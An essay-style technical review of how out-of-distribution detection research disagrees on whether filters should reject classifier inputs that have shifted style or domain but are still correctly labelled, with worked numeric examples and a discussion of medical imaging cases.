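# Whether to reject inputs a classifier gets right after a change of style or domain

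## Familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, and what it means to reject them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose an engineer trains one on photographs of animals and later gives it a pencil sketch of a dog. The classifier correctly outputs "dog". But the engineer has also added a filter after the classifier to catch pictures unlike the training photographs. The sketch looks very different from those photographs, so the filter discards the answer and sends the sketch to a person, who also labels it "dog".

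Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, which is roughly the source that supplied the training examples. Engineers build OOD filters because a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot answer "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which people upload selfies. Without a filter, the classifier labels each face as a dish. The survey's other example is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. Rejecting an input means withholding the model's answer and sending the input elsewhere, for example to a person.

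Everyone agrees that the filter should reject the selfie, but researchers disagree about the sketch. Some would reject it because it departs from the training data. Others would accept it because a drawn dog is still a dog, and dog is one of the classifier's classes. A third group would accept it only if the classifier labels it correctly. The last two groups both accept this sketch, but if the same classifier labeled another sketch of a dog "cat", only the second group would accept it.

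### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A filter of this kind computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), the filter accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it if s(x) < τ. Most of the technical literature is about finding a better score.

The standard baseline needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. For each class i on its list, the network computes a raw number zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

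pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities belongs to the class that the model outputs. It is also used as a confidence score, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline for comparing other methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse. With made-up logits of 7, 2 and 1, a photograph of a dog gets an MSP of 99%. The pencil sketch, with made-up logits of 4, 2 and 1, gets 84%. The model labels both "dog", but a threshold of 90% would accept the photograph and reject the sketch.

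The 84% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, because the exponential grows so fast that it turns modest gaps between logits into near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class got an average probability of 91%. The score is still useful for ranking inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, the pictures their network got wrong had an average MSP of 80%, but most of the ones it got right scored higher.

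The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the filter should accept has a higher score than a randomly chosen input it should reject. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. On those CIFAR-10 pictures, with right answers to accept and wrong ones to reject, MSP reached 93%.

An AUROC requires no threshold, which is a large part of its appeal. A deployed filter does require one, so many papers also report results at the threshold that lets 95% of the ordinary test inputs through. But computing an AUROC still requires deciding beforehand which inputs should be accepted and which rejected, including the sketch. Suppose the photograph scores 99%, the sketch 84%, a second dog photograph 95%, and two pictures of things that are not on the list, a bicycle and a teapot, 92% and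 60%. If the sketch should be rejected, comparing the two photographs with the three rejects gives six pairs. The photograph scores higher in all six, so the AUROC is 100%. If the sketch should be accepted, there are again six pairs, but the sketch scores lower than the bicycle, so the AUROC drops to five in six, or 83%. The classifier and its scores are the same in both cases, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows whether the sketches were counted as inputs to accept or to reject.

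### Two kinds of shift

The sketch differs from the training photographs in one way and the bicycle in another, and both kinds of difference have formal definitions in the literature. In these definitions, p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) is the probability of class y given input x.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and test, p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x). ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be tested on sketches or blurred photographs, and one trained on X-rays from one hospital's machine may be tested on X-rays from another's. The test inputs' classes all appear in the training data, and the correct label for a picture of a dog is still "dog".

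Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data. If Y_train is the set of training classes and Y_test is the set of classes the new inputs belong to, then Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅. The classifier always gets these inputs wrong because it can only predict classes in Y_train.

Covariate shift and semantic shift can happen at once. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested them separately and together using DomainNet, a collection of pictures in 345 classes and several visual styles. They trained a network only on photographs of the first 173 classes. Sketches of those classes then served as examples of covariate shift (which they call "non-semantic shift"), photographs of the other 172 classes as examples of semantic shift, and sketches of those 172 as examples of both. They counted everything except photographs of the first 173 classes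 as out-of-distribution. The dog sketch at the start of this section is therefore hardly contrived, since even when their network named a sketch correctly, the test counted it as one that a good detector should flag.

These definitions are applied a little loosely in practice. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays roughly the same, whereas the 2021 survey notes that new classes also bring new-looking inputs. The survey's version is probably safer, since bicycles do not look like dogs. In either version, the kind of shift depends on the class list as much as on the picture. For example, one of Anthony and colleagues' classifiers sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. An ink mark on the skin is covariate shift there, because the lesion is still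 one or the other. Another classifier sorts photographs of pills by defect (contamination, crack, faulty imprint, scratch or none). An ink mark on a pill is a defect missing from that list, so they count it as semantic shift.

### Five groups of input, five definitions

From here on, an ordinary input is one from the same source and classes as the training data, a shifted input is one under covariate shift, and a new-class input is one under semantic shift. The classifier may be right or wrong about ordinary and shifted inputs but is always wrong about new-class inputs, which makes five groups. Averly and Chao (2023) divide test data this way in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, and the five groups are enough to distinguish the main definitions of what a filter should reject.

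Hsu and colleagues' test applies the broadest rule, which is to reject every shifted input. Semantic-shift-only rejection means rejecting only inputs from new classes. The 2021 survey describes it as the mainstream position, and adds that for most tasks the "distribution" in OOD detection should mean the distribution of labels. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) agree about what to reject, but they insist that the test also include shifted inputs from familiar classes, which a detector should accept. One of their benchmarks starts from a classifier trained on handwritten digits and adds more than 26,000 photographed street numbers, which a detector must accept because they show the same digits.

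The other two definitions depend on the model's answer. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a filter should reject new-class inputs and any familiar-class input that the model gets wrong. They apply "unknown" to individual samples rather than classes, so a lion that the model mistakes for a tiger counts as unknown to that model. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, studied the same rule under the name unified open-set recognition. Averly and Chao apply it explicitly to shifted inputs and call the result model-specific detection. In their formula, where f(x) is the classifier's output and y is the true class, the filter should accept x if f(x) = y and reject it otherwise.

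| Definition | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, wrong | Shifted, correct | Shifted, wrong | New-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every shift | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Semantic-shift-only rejection | accept | accept | accept* | accept* | reject |
| Full-spectrum detection | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Unified open-set recognition | accept | reject | accept* | reject* | reject |
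| Model-specific detection | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |

*The definition's own standard tests contain no inputs of this group, so the entry is an inference from the rule.

The asterisks matter, because without them the table would have only three different rows. Semantic-shift-only rejection and full-spectrum detection give the same verdict on every group, and so do unified open-set recognition and model-specific detection. The two approaches in each pair differ in what researchers test. In a typical semantic-shift-only test, CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data, and a detector must distinguish it from images outside its ten classes, such as street numbers. The test includes no sketches or blurred versions of the ten classes, so a detector could do very well on it and still reject every sketch of a dog. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark that covers both semantic-shift-only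 and full-spectrum detection, most existing work studies the semantic-shift-only setting. The tests for unified open-set recognition have the same gap. The larger benchmark of Kim and colleagues consists of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, photographs from 200 similar classes, and further sets of food, objects and scenes from classes far removed from the original 200. Cen and colleagues use CIFAR-100 with two sets of new-class pictures, and they do the equivalent with video clips.

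As the column for wrong ordinary inputs shows, a perfect filter under the first three definitions accepts these errors, and there can be many of them. In the DomainNet experiment, the plain version of the network was right on about 74% of ordinary photographs. The test counted the rest as inputs the detector should accept, although the network got them wrong.

### The definitions at work on 1,000 inputs

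We can compare the definitions using an invented stream of 1,000 inputs. The classifier gets 570 of the 600 ordinary inputs right and 210 of the 300 shifted ones. The last 100 belong to new classes, so it must get them all wrong. With no filter, 220 wrong answers reach the user. We then give each definition a perfect filter, which rejects exactly the inputs that should be rejected under that definition.

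| Definition | Inputs rejected | Correct answers lost | Inputs accepted | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every shift | 400 | 210 | 600 | 30 |
| Semantic-shift-only and full-spectrum | 100 | 0 | 900 | 120 |
| Unified open-set and model-specific | 220 | 0 | 780 | 0 |

When the filter rejects every shifted input, 95% of the accepted answers are right, but more than half of the 400 rejected inputs had correct answers too. A filter that rejects only semantic shifts rejects no correct answers, but it lets through 120 errors, 90 of them on shifted inputs. Improving this filter can't remove those errors, because it already rejects exactly what its definition says it should.

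Full-spectrum and model-specific detection are easy to confuse because both accept the correctly labeled dog sketch. In this stream, both should accept all 210 shifted inputs that the classifier gets right. They differ on the 90 shifted inputs and 30 ordinary inputs that it gets wrong, which a full-spectrum filter should accept and a model-specific filter should reject. Evidence that existing filters reject too many correctly labeled sketches is therefore a reason not to reject every shifted input, but it does not help in choosing between these two approaches.

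The zero in the bottom row assumes a perfect model-specific filter, which would detect every mistake the classifier makes. Nobody has such a filter. The table compares goals, and the goal with the best result in the table may be the hardest to get close to in practice.

Under some definitions, the number of inputs rejected also depends on the classifier. If a better classifier got all 600 ordinary and all 300 shifted inputs right, the model-specific filter would reject only the 100 new-class inputs, as the full-spectrum filter does. If the classifier instead got every ordinary input right and every shifted input wrong, the model-specific filter would reject 400, as would a filter that rejects every shift. Averly and Chao treat the two rival definitions as special cases of their own, each correct for a certain idealized classifier. Real classifiers fall in between, as does the one in the example,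 which gets 70% of shifted inputs right. Which inputs unified open-set recognition rejects depends on the classifier in the same way. Rejecting every shift, semantic-shift-only rejection and full-spectrum detection don't depend on the classifier, since they consider only an input's source and class.

### How the dispute arose

Most of this disagreement goes back to one paper, in which Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether one can predict that a classifier will make an error on a given input, and whether one can predict that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed MSP as a first answer to both questions. It worked reasonably well for both, which may have made the questions look more alike than they are.

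Hendrycks and Gimpel's out-of-distribution data mixed the two kinds of shift without comment. Some of it came from new classes, as when they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five others. But they also took a classifier that sorts amateur film reviews into positive and negative, and counted product reviews and snippets by professional critics as out-of-distribution. Those are also positive or negative, so in present terms they are shifted inputs. Another test used shifted inputs too, adding airport or restaurant noise to speech. The noise barely affected one speech network, whose error rate was 29.69% on the ordinary test recordings and 30.43% on the noisy ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a separate detector that picked out the noisy recordings anyway, and remarked that this may be important in practice even when an input does not greatly confuse the network.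 Their paper thus contains early forms of both rejecting every shift and rejecting errors.

Later researchers mostly took up one question or the other. According to Kim and colleagues (2021), researchers studying misclassification drew all their test inputs from a single distribution, so they never tested on new classes, while those studying OOD detection tried to tell one dataset from another and ignored whether the model's answers on the first were right. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts four separate fields, each with its own metrics and baselines, that work on some version of failure detection, the task of flagging wrong predictions whatever their cause.

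None of these fields clearly covered covariate shift. According to Yang and colleagues' *ImageNet-OOD*, it became an explicit part of OOD detection only in 2020, when Hsu and colleagues counted all of it as out-of-distribution. The 2021 survey called detecting covariate shift controversial. In 2022, the full-spectrum proposal instead counted covariate-shifted inputs from familiar classes as in-distribution. In 2023, Averly and Chao proposed labeling each input by whether the classifier gets it right.

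Researchers have not agreed on any of these proposals. Anthony and colleagues (2026) count photographs of skin lesions with ink or a color chart in the frame as out-of-distribution, even when the classifier diagnoses them correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats shifted images, some of them from the OpenOOD benchmark, as inputs to detect, on the grounds that a network's results on them may be unreliable. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a full-spectrum test, in which shifted images count as in-distribution. A low score on a shifted image therefore improves a detector's result in the 2025 paper but worsens it in the full-spectrum test.

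## The case for rejecting every shifted input

A classifier's test accuracy applies only to inputs like the test data. High accuracy on clean photographs of skin lesions, for example, is weak evidence of accuracy on photographs with pen marks. People who would reject every shifted input therefore argue that a system should not answer automatically when an input falls outside the conditions it was tested under, even if the answer is right.

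Few papers argue that a system should reject every shifted input. Some propose that it withhold its answer, while others propose only a warning that the input is unusual. Anthony and colleagues, who give the fullest recent defense, accept that some shifts do no harm.

### One variable for both kinds of shift

Hsu and colleagues, who counted sketches of familiar classes as out-of-distribution, worried that a classifier given a shifted input outputs a class as usual, with nothing to alert the user if the class is wrong. They wanted the model to make no prediction on inputs from new classes and to reject low-confidence predictions on familiar classes from a new source. Since a model generally cannot tell these two cases apart, they proposed to handle both with a single variable d, which is d_in if the input comes from the training distribution and d_out if it does not.

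The same variable gives them an explanation of overconfidence. An ordinary classifier, they argue, takes d_in for granted, so the probability it outputs for class y is really a conditional one:

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

Suppose an odd input has only a 10% chance of coming from the training distribution, and a 9% chance of both coming from it and showing a dog. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives 0.9, so the classifier outputs "dog" with 90% confidence. To separate the two probabilities, Hsu and colleagues built a network that computes each logit as a fraction, hᵢ(x)/g(x), trained it only on ordinary inputs, and used the largest numerator as the score. The numerator and denominator aren't guaranteed to match the two probabilities, and Hsu and colleagues claim only that training pushes them in that direction.

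In the DomainNet experiment, this fraction score detected changes of style much better than new classes. The last two columns of the table show the share of inputs each score rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Inputs to reject | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, fraction score | Rejected, MSP | Rejected, fraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.8% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
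| Sketches of familiar classes | 75.5% | 84.5% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Infographics of familiar classes | 79.6% | 89.0% | 23.5% | 45.4% |
| Quick doodles of familiar classes | 78.8% | 96.9% | 21.1% | 83.1% |

These results help the case somewhat, since a rule against shifted inputs is useful only if detectors can find them. Still, the fraction score let through more than 60% of the sketches. The reasoning also has a gap, because Hsu and colleagues set out to reject low-confidence predictions on shifted inputs, but their test rewards low scores even on sketches the classifier names correctly. A single variable for both kinds of shift cannot express the difference between rejecting low-confidence predictions and rejecting correct ones.

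### Covariate-shift detection as a task of its own

In some jobs, the user wants to detect the change in appearance itself. In their 2021 survey, Yang and colleagues call this "sensory anomaly detection" and give forged artworks, image forensics and factory inspection as examples. A museum wants to know that a portrait is forged even if it shows the same face as the original. But these systems don't have to sort their normal inputs into classes, so they have no correct classification to lose. They are good evidence that covariate shift can be worth detecting, but not that a classifier should withhold its answer each time.

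Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang, in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity* (2022), applied the task of detecting shifted inputs to classifiers, because standard training guarantees performance only when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. They think the system should flag unfamiliar styles even if better training raises accuracy on them. In one of their tests, a classifier is trained on photographs and the detector must flag paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes.

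Their own detector blends the test picture with 16 random training pictures, raising the training share in steps of 5% up to 20%, and tracks the probability of the originally predicted class. The score is the area under the curve of that probability. The detector beat all its rivals on the image tests. Other researchers had found three newer scores better than MSP at spotting new classes, but these did much worse than MSP at spotting new styles. One of them, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the input. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a modified ODIN had beaten MSP on sketches by five points, so the ranking may depend on the dataset or the tuning.

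Gokhale and colleagues also trained a model to sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative, and tested how well detectors could flag reviews from three other websites. Blending reached an average AUROC of 75%, against 69% for MSP. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of Yelp reviews, Blending accepted 79% of the reviews from the other sites.

Shift is easier to detect than error because an engineer only has to compare new inputs with old ones. Checking whether the classifier's answers are right requires the correct answers, which nobody has at the moment of decision. According to *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), this makes covariate shift the only kind of distribution shift that anyone can identify in ordinary deployment. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) gives the same reason for calling the detection of covariate shift practical.

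Detectron, the method in the 2022 paper, trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on familiar data but disagree with it on a new batch of inputs. If they still mostly agree on the new batch, the training data probably determine the answers for it. If they easily learn to disagree, the batch has probably shifted in a harmful way. Detectron can work with as few as ten new examples, but it tests a whole batch and cannot identify which inputs to reject. It should also pass a batch of sketches if all the classifiers agree on them. Detectron therefore supports raising an alarm about a new source of data more than it supports rejecting each shifted input.

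A rule based on shift also stays the same when the classifier changes. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that Averly and Chao's model-specific detection gives every model its own criteria for rejection, even on the same dataset, and relies on a robust classifier to begin with. Under model-specific detection, a hospital that replaced its classifier would have to work out again which pictures to send to a doctor. Rejecting every shifted input avoids that work, but only because it ignores how good the new classifier is.

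### Pictures that no longer contain the answer

Anthony and colleagues argue that models should not learn to handle some shifted inputs. They reject the view that models ought to generalize to all covariate shift, leaving detectors to catch only new classes. In medicine, they say, a shift can hide, distort or remove the visual cues that a diagnosis depends on, which makes the question ill-posed even if the list of classes is unchanged. The model may still output a class with high confidence. If that class is correct, they call it "correctness by coincidence" and say the prediction is no more trustworthy for being correct. In their view, the right response is to flag the input and discard the prediction.

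Suppose ink completely covers some lesions, and one in ten of those lesions is malignant. A classifier that labels every covered lesion "benign" is right nine times out of ten without using any information about the patient. A filter that accepted every correct answer and rejected every wrong one would accept those nine. A doctor would want all ten patients photographed again, which would happen if the filter rejected every image with a covered lesion.

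This seems to me the best argument for the rule's verdict on correct shifted inputs, but it does not cover all of them.

A pencil sketch of a dog loses color and texture but keeps everything a viewer needs to recognize the dog. An ordinary photograph in which a sofa hides most of the dog may be impossible to classify, even though it involves no shift. Anthony and colleagues partly accept this, describing covariate shift as a continuum from harmless corruptions to artifacts that invalidate the task, with no agreed boundary between them.

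They also write that many earlier works treat covariate shift as out-of-distribution for these reasons, citing Averly and Chao and OpenOOD v1.5. Neither is much of a precedent, because Averly and Chao accept the shifted inputs that the model gets right, and OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests accept every shifted input from a familiar class.

### Ink and color charts on skin photographs

The rule also needs a detector that can carry it out, and most of Anthony and colleagues' study tests how well existing detectors would do this. They trained classifiers on about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions without ink, rulers or color charts, and then tested whether detectors could separate clean test photographs from ones with ink or a chart. They also ran tests on chest X-rays, metal nuts and pills. In total, they ran 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, using three network architectures and 25 random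 seeds. They labeled the artifacts in 11,355 pictures by color.

Color turned out to matter a great deal for some methods. One of these is the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features z lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest training class:

s(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training features. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training pictures vary a lot. This score had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which resembles the reddish-brown lesions, than on black ink. The result is surprising because researchers usually assume that inputs more similar to the training data are harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues named it the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

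Their explanation is that differences in color lie mostly along the high-variance directions that the Mahalanobis score discounts. Two experiments support the idea that an artifact is easier to detect when its color is close to that of the object the classifier looks for. In the first, they trained models to recognize enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and added a small square to the test pictures. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the models, dark squares became easier to detect. In the second, they digitally turned the red, orange and yellow charts in the skin photographs black and changed nothing else, which lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%.

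The 31.5% figure needs some care because only 22 photographs had red ink and no other color, compared with 839 that had only black. A significance test comparing red with green ink gave a very small p-value, but it compared 25 retrained models on the same few pictures, so it cannot rule out that the red-ink pictures were unusual. Computing the score from certain other layers of the network also removes the gap. Across the real ink and chart pictures, methods that use internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the color was unlike the lesion, while methods based on the model's confidence lost 1.5.

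The low scores matter more to the case for the rule than the gap does. The table shows the AUROC of three methods on one of the networks. NuSA, which analyzes what the network's final layer ignores, had the best score of all 40 methods on images with ink that didn't resemble the lesion.

| Method | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Green, blue, black or gray charts |
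|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| MSP | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| NuSA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 53.2% |

Even NuSA ranks the inked photograph as more ordinary than the clean one in a quarter of comparisons, and it performs close to chance on the color charts. The Mahalanobis score does well on the charts but poorly on ink, so a hospital that wanted to reject every shifted photograph would have to know in advance which artifacts to expect. Anthony and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score on green, purple and black ink to 75.8% by removing five color-sensitive directions from the features. But they used pictures with color charts to find those directions, so the fix requires examples of a related artifact.

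Classification accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by nine on those with black ink. These drops are a good reason to want a warning, but they don't show that the pictures were ill-posed. The classifier's training images contained no ink, and a dermatologist might read the same lesions without trouble. Even with a nine-point drop, the classifier could still be right about many of the photographs, and rejecting every shifted input would discard all of those correct answers.

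### Conditions that somebody has tested

The argument about ill-posed pictures covers only some shifts. A broader argument is that accuracy under one set of conditions is no guide to accuracy under another. Medical device regulators take a related view. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), contains ten principles for devices that use AI. Under these principles, devices should be tested in clinically relevant conditions, taking account of the patients, the clinical environment and the measurements the device receives, and users should know the acceptable inputs and known limitations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) points readers to the same principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*.

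In April 2026, IMDRF followed with a longer draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which is neither regulation nor guidance. It lists out-of-distribution inputs among the risks of medical AI and warns that a model may not perform as expected if it is used in a different context from the one it was validated in. Manufacturers can use stress tests to find a model's operational bounds and then tell users about them. The draft also recommends mechanisms to check that a device's inputs meet specifications.

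Neither document tells manufacturers to withhold every answer on an unfamiliar input. The IMDRF draft also lists alert fatigue and under-reliance among the risks, and a filter that stopped every unusual picture could make both worse. The draft treats robustness outside ideal conditions as worth demonstrating.

More importantly, developers can test a classifier on conditions that its training data didn't cover. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on X-rays from one hospital and then tests it on 2,000 labeled X-rays from another. The second hospital's X-rays are shifted inputs because they come from a new source, but they are within the tested conditions. The argument from testing therefore gives no reason to reject them. It supports a narrower rule, which rejects inputs from conditions that nobody has tested.

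Software can enforce part of that rule without a detection score. A hospital usually knows which machine produced an X-ray and can check it against a list of tested machines. Ink and color charts are harder to screen for because, as Anthony and colleagues point out, medical metadata does not reveal them. The filter then has to use the image itself, and existing image-based detectors are weakest at catching some of the shifts that matter.

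### The correct answers that the rule discards

The main objection to rejecting every shifted input is that the rule discards correct answers, and discards more of them as classifiers improve. In the earlier stream of 1,000 inputs, it discarded 210 correct answers and prevented 90 errors, or a little over two correct answers lost per error prevented. If a better classifier got 285 of the 300 shifted inputs right, the rule would discard 285 correct answers and prevent 15 errors, or 19 per error. Developers who made a model generalize better would see almost none of the benefit.

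Defenders can reply that nobody knew those answers were correct. The figures of 210 and 285 come from labels, which a deployed system does not have. The hospital sees 300 unusual pictures and 300 confident answers, and has no measured accuracy by which to judge whether its classifier is the good one or the bad one.

On its own, this reply would also justify rejecting ordinary inputs, because nobody knows at the time that those answers are correct either. But the developer has measured the accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is 95% in the example, and could use a labeled sample to measure it on shifted inputs too. Suppose the classifier gets 59 randomly chosen sketches right in a row. A classifier with 95% accuracy on sketches would do this less than 5% of the time, so the true accuracy is probably higher. Anyone who still wants to reject sketches then needs a reason other than not knowing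 the classifier's accuracy on them.

The reply is stronger for rare shifts. Only 22 photographs are in red ink, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time on such photographs would have about a one in ten chance of classifying all 22 correctly, so even a perfect score would not rule out a 10% error rate. Nobody can label examples of an artifact that has not yet appeared.

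## The case for accepting every input from a familiar class

A filter that rejects only new classes does not require measuring the classifier's accuracy on sketches or red ink. It accepts every sketch of a dog, even one that the classifier labels a cat. Some people defend this because they want to find new classes and are not interested in errors on old ones. Others, who favor full-spectrum detection, want classifiers to handle unfamiliar styles and object to filters that discard the classifiers' answers on such inputs.

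### Finding new classes

Suppose ecologists use a classifier to sort camera-trap pictures into 91 kinds of animal. They want to know when an animal that is not on the list appears, so that they can collect and label pictures of it and train the classifier to recognize a 92nd class. Training an existing model on new classes as they turn up is a form of continual learning. A foggy picture of a deer that the classifier mislabels as an elk is no use for this, because deer is already on the list.

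A filter that rejects wrong answers instead of new classes would waste the ecologists' time. In the earlier stream of 1,000 inputs, a perfect filter of this kind rejects 220, but only 100 of them are from new classes, so the ecologists would also have to look through 120 inputs from familiar classes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* lists the discovery of new categories as one use of OOD detection, but it also lists safety-critical applications, where this argument is much weaker. If a classifier misdiagnoses a patient, it doesn't help the patient that the correct diagnosis was one of the classifier's classes. Even the ecologists have a reason to care about shifted inputs. A filter that rejects every foggy picture would make new animals hard to find among the familiar ones it rejects, and a test without foggy pictures would not reveal the problem.

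### What the usual tests reward

Yang and colleagues, who proposed full-spectrum detection in 2022, made a similar complaint about the usual tests. They argued mainly that machine learning aims to generalize beyond the training data. A classifier that learned from photographs and recognizes a sketch of a dog has generalized this way, so a filter that discards its answer defeats that aim.

They also showed that a filter can do almost perfectly on the usual tests with hardly any information about an input's class. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and checked how well various scores separated other MNIST digits from letters, clothes, textures and photographs. One score used only crude statistics of a picture's appearance, which contain hardly any information about which digit it shows. Its AUROC was about 99.8% or more on every set, while MSP's was 88.8% on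 the letters.

Yang and colleagues then added 35,330 digits in other styles, most of them photographed street numbers, to the 10,000 MNIST digits that a filter should accept. MSP's AUROC on the letters fell from 88.8% to 32.5%, much worse than guessing. The letters look a lot like the training digits, and the network was usually more confident about a letter than about a digit in a new style.

*OpenOOD v1.5* gives two further reasons for accepting shifted inputs. First, a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Second, systems usually withhold an answer, or at least mark it as unreliable, when the filter flags the input, so training a classifier to recognize blurry dogs is no use if the filter flags them all.

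The argument depends on these reasons because the formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* does not support it. Under that definition, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its inputs, taken with their labels, fall in a region where the training distribution has practically no probability. For an animal classifier trained only on photographs, pictures of cars and sketches of dogs both meet this condition, yet the benchmark counts the sketches as in-distribution.

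### Subtracting the style

If existing scores confuse style with class, one remedy is to measure the style separately and subtract it. Yang and colleagues' own score, SEM, works this way. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Let x stand for these features, x_s for the part that carries the class, and x_n for the part that carries the style. The ideal score would be log p(x_s), which is high for a familiar class in any style. But a network's features mix class and style together, so Yang and colleagues assume that the two are independent:

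p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

To estimate p(x), they take the features from the end of the network, compress them if there are more than 50, and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. To measure style, they use the network's first layer, where each channel responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a patch of color. They compute each channel's mean and standard deviation over the whole picture, which records how much of each pattern there is but not where. They estimate the probability of these numbers with a second mixture, which has three clusters. They also fine-tune the network beforehand so that training pictures get a high style probability and artificially blended pictures get a low one.

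Some made-up numbers show how the subtraction should work.

| Input | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Photographed 7 | −50 | −35 | −15 |
| Handwritten letter | −45 | −5 | −40 |

The photographed 7 is even more unusual than the letter when judged by log p(x) alone. But it is unusual almost entirely because of its style, so it scores the same as the handwritten 7 after the subtraction.

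The independence assumption is doubtful for most photographs. In general, p(x) = p(x_s | x_n) p(x_n), so the subtraction leaves log p(x_s | x_n), which measures how common the class is among pictures in that style. Suppose the training data show camels on sand and polar bears on snow. A picture of a camel on snow has a familiar class and a familiar style, but the combination is rare, so it gets a low score and the filter may reject it. Full-spectrum detection is supposed to accept such inputs. Even if class and style were independent, the cancellation would only be approximate, because the two probabilities come from different layers. Style and class also may not always be separable.

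Yang and colleagues tested SEM on three benchmarks that include shifted inputs among those to accept. DIGITS is the one with the street numbers. OBJECTS starts from CIFAR-10 and adds corrupted versions of its pictures and pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. COVID starts from chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, labeled as infected or not, and adds 375 X-rays of infected patients from two other sources. The table gives the average AUROC for new classes that resemble the familiar ones ("near-OOD") and for those that don't ("far-OOD").

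| Benchmark | New classes | MSP | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | near | 36.1% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| DIGITS | far | 54.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| OBJECTS | near | 71.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| OBJECTS | far | 72.3% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| COVID | near | 21.7% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| COVID | far | 29.7% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM has the best score in five of the six rows, but subtracting the style contributes less to this than one might expect. On DIGITS, log p(x) alone reached an AUROC of 87.3% for near-OOD inputs, and the subtraction raised it to only 88.5%. It helped more for far-OOD inputs, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. The gains on OBJECTS are also modest in practice, since SEM still accepted 87% of near-OOD pictures when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar-class ones.

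Discounting style can also discard useful evidence. On COVID, SEM separated chest X-rays from CT scans almost perfectly, but it got only 52.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like trucks and frogs. The Mahalanobis score got 77.1%. A color photograph of a truck looks nothing like an X-ray, but a score that discounts style may ignore that difference. Yang and colleagues explain SEM's weaker far-OOD results in much the same way.

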